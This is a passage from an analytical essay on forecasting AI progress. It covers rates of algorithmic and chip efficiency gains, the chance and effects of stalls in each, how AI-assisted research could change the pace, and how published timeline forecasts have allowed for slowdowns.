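Gundlach and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the progress on the science test came from this extra spending. They measured scores on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The trend in their main sample was 1.30 a year, and 0.68 once they held the cost of running the test constant. A score of 50% would rise in a year to 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second. On the mathematics test, holding cost constant lowered the trend only from 2.6 to 2.2.

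The "half" result for science is less certain than it sounds because it depends on which models are included. Among the seven models that set records on the science test, the trend was 1.00 with or without the adjustment for cost, though seven models are too few to settle the question.

| What the estimate measures | Source | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for the same language-model performance, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 2.5× | about 2× after a proposed correction |
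| Training compute for the same capability, most capable models | Epoch AI | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Training compute for the same capability, best algorithms | Epoch AI | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Running cost of a fixed science score, without chip gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Running cost of a fixed mathematics score, without chip gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |

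Training a model and running one are different services, so averaging these rows would be a mistake. For effective training compute, a reasonable central rate is six-fold a year, with three-fold and nine-fold as the low and high cases. After three years, the low, central and high rates give gains of 27-fold, 216-fold and 729-fold. For the cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance, about three-fold a year is a better rate, with chip gains added separately.

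### What textbook algorithms did

None of these records is long enough to show how often algorithmic progress stops. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), a survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, is the closest thing to a long record, and it covers conventional computer algorithms since the 1940s. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list, and traced 113 families using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers.

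About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use them in new ways. Between 30% and 43% improved at least as fast as computer hardware, depending on the size of the problem.

Algorithms improved in jumps with long gaps between them. According to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*, an algorithm family (a group of algorithms that solve the same problem) had eight algorithms on average, and only a couple of them were more efficient than their predecessors. If researchers have worked on a typical family for 50 years, that is about one improvement every 25 years.

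Better algorithms can bring enormous speedups, and the size of the speedup depends on the size of the problem. Replacing a method that needs n² steps for n items with one that needs n log₂ n makes the work about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. Improvement can also end for good. Mathematicians have proved that sorting by comparing items takes at least about n log₂ n steps in general, and merge sort had already reached that limit in the 1940s.

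Training methods differ from these families in two ways. Sherry and Thompson (2022) point out in a later brief on the survey that AI benchmarks lack the mathematically defined problems and provably best answers that textbook algorithms have. Forecasters therefore have no proven minimum for the compute needed to train a capable model.

Training also combines many methods, including the model's design, the optimizer that adjusts it, the choice of data and how text is divided into pieces. If there were 20 such parts and each improved on average once in 25 years, an improvement would arrive about every 15 months. The chance of three years without one would be 9%, compared with 89% for a single part. AI has far more researchers than most textbook problems had, so the real gaps are probably shorter.

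That argument works best if the small changes add up to most of the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how much compute modern components save by removing them from a small Transformer one at a time. Most saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped. The researchers then extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Those two changes make up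 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The 88% figure is uncertain because the largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude. If it is even roughly right, the smooth trend in AI partly reflects a few big ideas that brought larger gains as training runs grew. The long gaps between big ideas would be easier to see if the runs stopped growing, so the textbook record would be a better guide to algorithmic progress at constant compute than to progress during a boom.

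### Progress by the calendar or by effort

A time-based forecast multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by the same factor each year:

A(t) = A(0) · e^(gt).

At sixfold a year, g is 1.79. An effort-based forecast uses cumulative research, R, instead:

A(t) = A(0) · (R(t)/R(0))^r.

This is Wright's law with research in place of production, and the two forecasts agree for as long as research keeps growing at its old rate. Research here means both the work of researchers and the computation they use for experiments. The exponent comes from past growth rates, as Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains:

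r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

Outsiders can't measure research inputs well, but it is plausible to assume they triple each year, close to the growth in AI computing capacity sold in 2025. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, r is then 1.79/1.10, or 1.63. Returns still diminish in the sense that matters to a budget, because each doubling of efficiency requires adding 53% to all the research done so far, and that total keeps growing.

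The table shows the gain in efficiency for different research paths, with r = 1.63.

| Yearly research input | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling | 6× | 216× | 7,800× |
| Grows 50% a year | 4.0× | 26× | 120× |
| Stays level | 3.4× | 11× | 21× |
| Halves at once, then stays level | 2.0× | 4.9× | 8.6× |

The time-based forecast (top row) is the same whatever happens to research. If research effort stays level, the time-based and effort-based forecasts for five years differ by a factor of about 370, a much larger gap than for chips. Splitting past progress equally between time and effort, as for other technologies with no direct evidence on the split, gives a forecast of about 400-fold progress.

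In this model, efficiency never stalls when research stays level. It still doubles in the second year and rises by about a third in the fifth. That is a severe slowdown, and a forecaster who expects AI budgets to level off should plan for it even if a true stall seems unlikely.

Limited evidence suggests that returns are diminishing. One sign is the overlap between improvements in the ablation experiments. Another comes from a public contest, running since May 2024, to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. At first, each doubling in the number of records cut training time by about 43%. After about the first dozen records, each doubling cut it by about 31%. However, the model is tiny, and the number of records is only a proxy for effort. If later records took more work than early ones, returns to effort fell even faster than these figures suggest.

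The estimate of r may be too high, because the measured rate of progress includes gains that came from larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods only match what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. If research inputs tripled in that year, the correction would lower r from 1.10 to 0.83.

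Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. This is a guess about private measurements, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now write code and run experiments, so research inputs could keep growing even if companies stopped hiring. In the example with r = 1.63, if budgets stay level but AI help doubles effective research each year, the five-year gain is about 590-fold, compared with 21-fold without the help.

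Better algorithms also create a feedback loop, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the models Davidson describes, progress accelerates if r is above one, even with fixed hardware, and fades if r is below one. Correcting r from 1.10 to 0.83 would therefore change the forecast from accelerating progress to fading progress.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In July, METR (2026) compared that estimate with another self-reported one, of about twofold, and noted that both came with advice to interpret them cautiously. On the narrow task of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude achieved a threefold speedup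 in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

When AI speeds up individual tasks, research as a whole speeds up by less. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and doesn't change the other half, research overall is only 1.6 times as fast. The most likely remaining constraint is computation for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, although individual training runs no longer need to be so large.

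METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) should be the best evidence on AI's overall effect on the pace of AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the published part that progress at Anthropic is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much.

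A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a different explanation. The slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup may simply reflect its adopting large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) a year after OpenAI.

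The public data fit both explanations, but the explanations lead to different forecasts. Gains from research done by AI could compound, while a switch to a new kind of training is closer to one of the textbook jumps, and its benefit may run out. Until more of the evidence is public, it is safer to assume that AI's help will offset part of any slowdown in budgets but will not speed progress beyond the sixfold rate. Much of the record behind that rate comes from years when AI did little research.

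### What a stall would look like

If b stopped rising while training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the best models would still gain about 0.27 a year on Epoch AI's scale, roughly half the rate before the stall. A forecaster who waited for capabilities to stop improving could therefore miss a complete stall in algorithms for as long as spending kept rising.

Forecasters would take a while to notice if the slope halved. The frontier would be only 0.07 below its old trend after three months and 0.30 below after a year. Epoch AI found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 of each other, so the shortfall would take about eight months to exceed the ordinary spread between leading models.

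Epoch AI's own test is faster but less reliable. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months. In simulations with no change, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The test looks for accelerations, and slowdowns are probably harder to detect because a model that fails to beat the record adds no new point to the frontier. The real breaks so far have been accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration in three of four measures.

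Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, looks like a more direct signal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common yardstick for developers. But it has already once suggested a stall while models were still improving. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives a loss of 0.279 for each of three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. The gains came from the later stage of training, which the loss doesn't cover.

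Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite error and mistake a return to an earlier rate of progress for a stall. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match. A return to 0.022 a year would look like a collapse, although capabilities grew quickly when that rate was normal.

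Outsiders also see a company's progress late. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.225 for Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November 2026, well below the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. A stall inside a company would therefore show up in public data only after a delay, and would then take about another eight months to stand out from the noise. Confirming it under the three-year rule would take much longer.

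If the effort-based model is right, research budgets can give forecasters an earlier warning of a slowdown. In the table, holding research level cuts the yearly gain from sixfold to 3.4-fold in the first year and to twofold in the second. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that a slowdown in compute would take perhaps two or three years to slow AI progress. If that is closer to the truth, one good year of algorithmic progress after budgets level off would not be evidence that a slowdown has been avoided.

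## Combining the parts into one forecast with an allowance for stalls

A forecast of effective compute needs a trend for each of its parts, the probability that each trend stalls, and a judgment about whether they tend to stall together. It is easiest to hold spending constant at first and add projected budgets at the end.

### Three years at constant spending

If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms sixfold, three years multiply effective compute by

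1.49³ × 6³ = 3.31 × 216 ≈ 715.

If a trend goes flat after the first year of a three-year forecast, the forecast gain falls by the same amount whether the two flat years are a pause or the start of a longer stall. If only chips go flat, the three-year gain is 1.49 × 216, or about 320. If only algorithms go flat, it is 3.31 × 6, or about 20. If both do, it is 1.49 × 6, or about 9.

On a logarithmic scale, one year without progress in algorithms lowers the forecast as much as four and a half years without progress in chips. The two risks would matter equally only if chips were four and a half times as likely to stall. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on algorithms, even though they have the worst data.

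The size of the gap depends on how fast algorithms normally improve. The table uses the low, central and high rates for training.

| Algorithmic gain per year | No flat years | Two for chips | Two for algorithms | Two for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 89 | 40 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 6× | 715 | 320 | 20 | 9 |
| 9× | 2,400 | 1,090 | 30 | 13 |

Even at the low rate of algorithmic progress, a two-year stall in algorithms cuts the forecast by a factor of nine, compared with 2.2 for a two-year stall in chips. Lowering the chip rate from 1.49-fold to 1.4-fold a year has a much smaller effect, reducing the central figure from 715 to about 590.

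The first column also shows that lowering the rate from sixfold to threefold reduces the forecast by a factor of eight, more than a whole flat year for algorithms does. Refining the stall hazard is of little use until the forecaster has thought hard about the rate.

### How likely a stall is, and how long it lasts

Yearly stall hazards of 5%, 10% and 20% give a 14%, 27% and 49% chance that at least one stall begins within three years.

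The 5% figure is the top of the working range for technologies with long records of falling cost. AI's records are much shorter, so a forecaster can reasonably use a higher figure, but 20% is hard to reconcile with the past. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. If no stall began in that time, the probability of such a record would be 9% with an annual hazard of 20%, 31% with 10%, and 57% with 5%. This evidence is weaker than it seems because few people would be forecasting AI today if it had stalled in 2014. The mixture below uses 10% for both parts as a cautious middle figure.

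The length of a stall makes no difference to a three-year forecast. A stall lasts at least three years by definition, so one that begins during the forecast period continues until the period ends.

The effect of a stall on a ten-year forecast depends heavily on how long it lasts and what happens afterwards. At 1.49-fold a year, chips would improve 54-fold in ten years without a stall. A five-year stall with no catching up reduces that gain to 7.3-fold, and a stall that begins after two years and never ends reduces it to 2.2-fold. If the cause is a shortage and prices return to the old trend line, as solar module prices did, the ten-year gain is still 54-fold. For chips, the forecaster can choose among these cases by cause, but for algorithms there is no record of stalls to show which case is typical.

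### Stalls that share a cause

Multiplying the two chances together assumes that stalls in chips and algorithms are independent. To relax this assumption, the table varies the share of each part's 10% yearly stall hazard that comes from events that stall both parts at once. Each part improves at its central rate until it stalls.

| Share of the hazard that is common to both | Neither stalls in three years | Both stall | Effective compute grows less than tenfold |
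|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 7% | 12% |
| Half | 62% | 16% | 15% |
| All | 73% | 27% | 19% |

Correlation makes both an undisturbed three years and a very bad three years more likely. A forecaster who reports only a median will not see this effect.

#### The link through research compute

The main reason to expect shared stalls is that researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues built this into a model of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

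Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments. F turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so growth in the time horizon slows in proportion to growth in compute.

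The forecast depends mainly on three assumptions: researchers' labour never limits progress, training and experimental compute grow at about the same rate, and F is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within groups, and 95% once they allowed for larger models having too little training data. The line bent slightly at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

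Under OpenAI's spending projections, month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. A week-long task is delayed by two years, or by seven if larger training runs bring diminishing returns. When the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

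Likewise, if budgets are level, the compute available for research grows only as fast as the price-performance of chips. The table assumes that research inputs had been tripling each year, that they consist entirely of compute, and that research spending is level too. It gives results for two values of r, the exponent on cumulative research: the earlier value of 1.63, and 0.95, the estimate of λ/β for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use.

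| What drives algorithmic progress | Three-year gain, chips improving | Three-year gain, chips flat throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 715 | 216 |
| Research compute, r = 1.63 | 86 | 11 |
| Research compute, r = 0.95 | 22 | 4 |

In the first row, a three-year chip stall lowers the forecast by a factor of 3.3. In the second, it lowers the forecast by a factor of eight, because the stall also slows research. Chip stalls therefore deserve more weight than simple multiplication gives them, but still less than algorithmic stalls.

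The 715 in the middle column assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year even if nobody spends more on research, which is hard to believe. Splitting past progress evenly between time and research gives about 250 instead. On the other hand, Whitfill and colleagues model algorithms as responding to compute within months. If the response takes two or three years, as Redwood Research guesses, much of the damage falls outside a three-year forecast.

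#### What the model rules out

Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, because compute is its only input to research. They acknowledge this and claim the model is accurate only until such a singularity starts.

That exclusion has become harder to defend. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven by extra AI labour rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute holds research back. He still thinks that compute could become the constraint later, or that progress may depend on ever larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026)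 emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* METR's conclusion that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared. The doubling happened while compute was still growing, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A forecast that includes stalls but no acceleration is biased toward slow progress. If AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress for one year, efficiency would rise 36-fold that year instead of sixfold, which would exactly offset one year with no progress.

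#### Causes that push in opposite directions

Some shocks make stalls in the two parts less likely to coincide. A boom tends to flatten price-performance while research budgets grow, and a bust does the reverse. Assuming a positive correlation between stalls is therefore much more reasonable when the cause is a physical limit on chips than when it is a shortage.

A deliberate slowdown, by law or by agreement between companies, could affect both parts at once, and forecasters usually leave it out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they also urge companies to pause or slow down. That assumption is sensible for forecasting the technology, but a forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

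### The mixture

With a 10% yearly hazard, each part has four possible outcomes over three years. It goes flat at once (10%), after one year of growth (9%), after two (8.1%), or not at all (72.9%). Two parts give 16 combinations, and half of each part's hazard comes from events that would stall both parts. Because the algorithmic rate is uncertain, the example gives threefold and ninefold a quarter of the weight each and sixfold a half, which makes 48 cases. Sorting the cases by size and adding up their chances gives the forecast.

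| Yearly stall hazard for each part | Median gain | Less than 100-fold | Less than tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 715 | 25% | 0% |
| 5% | 715 | 34% | 7% |
| 10% | 480 | 42% | 15% |
| 20% | 89 | 57% | 30% |

At hazards of up to 10%, allowing for stalls barely moves the median. It mostly adds a group of bad outcomes that had zero probability in the forecast without stalls. The sudden drop in the last row comes partly from using only three algorithmic rates, and a smoother spread of rates would give a smoother decline.

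The table leaves out ordinary noise in chip prices, which typically produces an error of a factor of 2.6 after three years. The figures also assume that algorithmic progress depends only on time. A forecaster who thinks research compute drives that progress should replace the central gain of 715 with roughly 250 and lower the other cases to match.

The last step is to account for spending. If budgets for the largest training runs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, every figure rises 43-fold over three years. If budgets halve and stay there, every figure halves, and research probably slows too. Because spending has such a large effect and depends on decisions, separate forecasts for two or three named budgets are clearer than one distribution that combines them.

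### How published forecasts allow for stalls

#### Slowing inputs

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, allows for slower growth in inputs rather than a yearly chance of a flat spell. Compute and labour grow more slowly as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy, and new ideas become harder to find. Working against these slowdowns, AI automates more of the research, and the time horizon may grow faster than exponentially.

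This approach attributes a slowdown to specific causes, which can then be debated. Compared with the same team's earlier model, slower growth in compute and labour delayed the forecast arrival of a "superhuman coder" by about a year, and counting experimental compute as an input delayed it by about another. A hazard rate alone can't be broken down this way. The drawback is that a gradual slowdown poorly represents five flat years, so the model probably understates how severe a stall could be. The team adjusts for this by judgement. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages, and put his 90th percentile at 2085.

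The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, switching from faster-than-exponential growth to a plain exponential delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Using a doubling time of about four months instead of the longer-run doubling time brought the date back to 2030. Kokotajlo also considered giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope, which would effectively be a hazard model.

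#### A ceiling on hardware

In earlier models, including Cotra's biological anchors report and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, hardware improves at a steady rate up to a limit. Long forecasts need such a limit because physics limits hardware, as the history of clock speed shows. If chips' performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, it would be about 160,000 times higher after 30 years, and it would be rash to assume that without checking whether it is possible.

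A ceiling on price-performance does little to allow for stalls over the next few years. At the current rate, chips would take 17 years to reach a limit of 1,000 times today's price-performance, and a shortage or a late generation of chips could stop progress long before then. The main errors in these models have also been in the rate of improvement. The Full Takeoff Model originally forecast artificial general intelligence in 2040, but compute and algorithms both improved faster than it assumed, and with newer data its median forecasts fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

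#### Plain extrapolation

The simplest forecast extends the trend line and ignores stalls. It has few parameters to get wrong, and its recent errors have mostly been on the slow side. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that Todd's own trend-based forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most of all. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). It has held up better since then. In November METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty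 et al., 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, though on a new and harder set of tasks.

Plain extrapolation still requires choosing a slope. A starting point of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months give tasks of about 14 working years after three years. The older doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025, gives a little under six working months. The AI Futures modelers offer a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. The fast trend dates from 2024, so the rule would support extending it to roughly 2029.

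#### Slowdowns that came late or not at all

Several forecasters allowed for a slowdown in 2026. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January update, predicted one in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason. This argument may still prove right.

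Instead the team kept moving its forecasts earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between four and 4.5, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August they had added other anchors because, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, nobody knows what time horizon amounts to fully automated coding. METR's November report was surprising even under the most aggressive version of their model, which had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times that month below 4%. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

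These misses all concern one period and one field, so they don't prove that slowdowns are unlikely. The same group's faster scenario, AI 2027, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. The misses do suggest that a good argument for an eventual slowdown is weak evidence about when it will happen. A forecast reflects that uncertainty better if it spreads the hazard of a slowdown over several years than if it puts a bend in the trend at 2026.

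### Whether a stall is visible now

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold a year. The doubling times below show how fast time horizons would grow if part of effective compute stopped growing. They use Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%, and a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year for spending on training runs.

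| What is happening | Growth in effective compute per year | Expected doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No stall | 31× | 5.3 months |
| Chips flat | 21× | 6.0 months |
| Algorithms flat | 5.2× | 11 months |
| Both flat | 3.5× | 15 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, observed | | 3.6 months |

The observed pace is strong evidence against a stall in algorithms up to when companies trained the latest public models. It is almost no evidence about chips, because a complete stall in their price-performance would lengthen the doubling time by less than a month. Forecasters have to look at chip prices to detect such a stall.

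The observed pace is also faster than the table's pace for no stall. Matching it at a constant 0.45% would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. Either algorithms have been improving much faster than sixfold a year, or newer training methods lengthen time horizons more per unit of effective compute than those used for the Llama and Qwen models. Both are probably true to some extent, so the table is best read as a guide to relative sizes.

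The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizon estimates were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

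Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is not always equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. The time horizon of a model improving at a constant rate would therefore rise quickly from three minutes to 30 and then appear to slow down. The leading models had passed that range by early 2025, so this effect can't explain the current pace, but it could make an older slowdown look like a stall.

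Evidence from messier work gives less support to the extrapolations. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on AI's performance on real tasks inside OpenAI. At 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The accelerations Epoch AI detected are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well.

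AI can be far worse at real work than at tests and still improve just as fast, so a large gap in level between the two is not a stall. Slower growth matters more, but June to October is only four months. If the slower growth continued, it would most likely mean a slowdown in one kind of work. The effective-compute forecast would not show that slowdown at all, because it describes inputs and not what people can do with them.

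### Mistakes that recur

1. Counting a stall twice. Epoch AI's chip trend already includes one pause between chip generations, so a separate allowance for such pauses subtracts them twice. The error is larger when algorithms depend on research compute. With r = 1.63, three flat years for chips already lower the gain from 86-fold to 11-fold. Adding a three-year algorithmic stall with the same cause would leave no progress at all.

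2. Using a ceiling as a median. With the rates fixed, 715 is the most that the example can produce, because every stall subtracts from it. It remains the median only while stalls are unlikely. A company's spending plan is often a ceiling as well, since it describes what happens if lenders and suppliers cooperate. A physical limit on chips is a ceiling of another kind, and tells a forecaster how far progress can go without saying when it will get there.

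3. Treating a price spike as a cost floor. Someone who took the solar module price of 2008 as the lowest that makers could manage would have been too high by a factor of almost six within five years. The price of memory in 2026 invites the same error.

4. Leaving the shared causes out. Separate stall terms for chips and algorithms look thorough, but with a 10% hazard for each they put the chance of a double stall at 7%, when it is 16% if half of the causes are common.

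5. Putting a date on the slowdown. A forecaster who is sure that reinforcement learning will run out of room should still spread the effect over several years. Had the whole slowdown gone into 2026, the forecast would have been wrong by the first spring.
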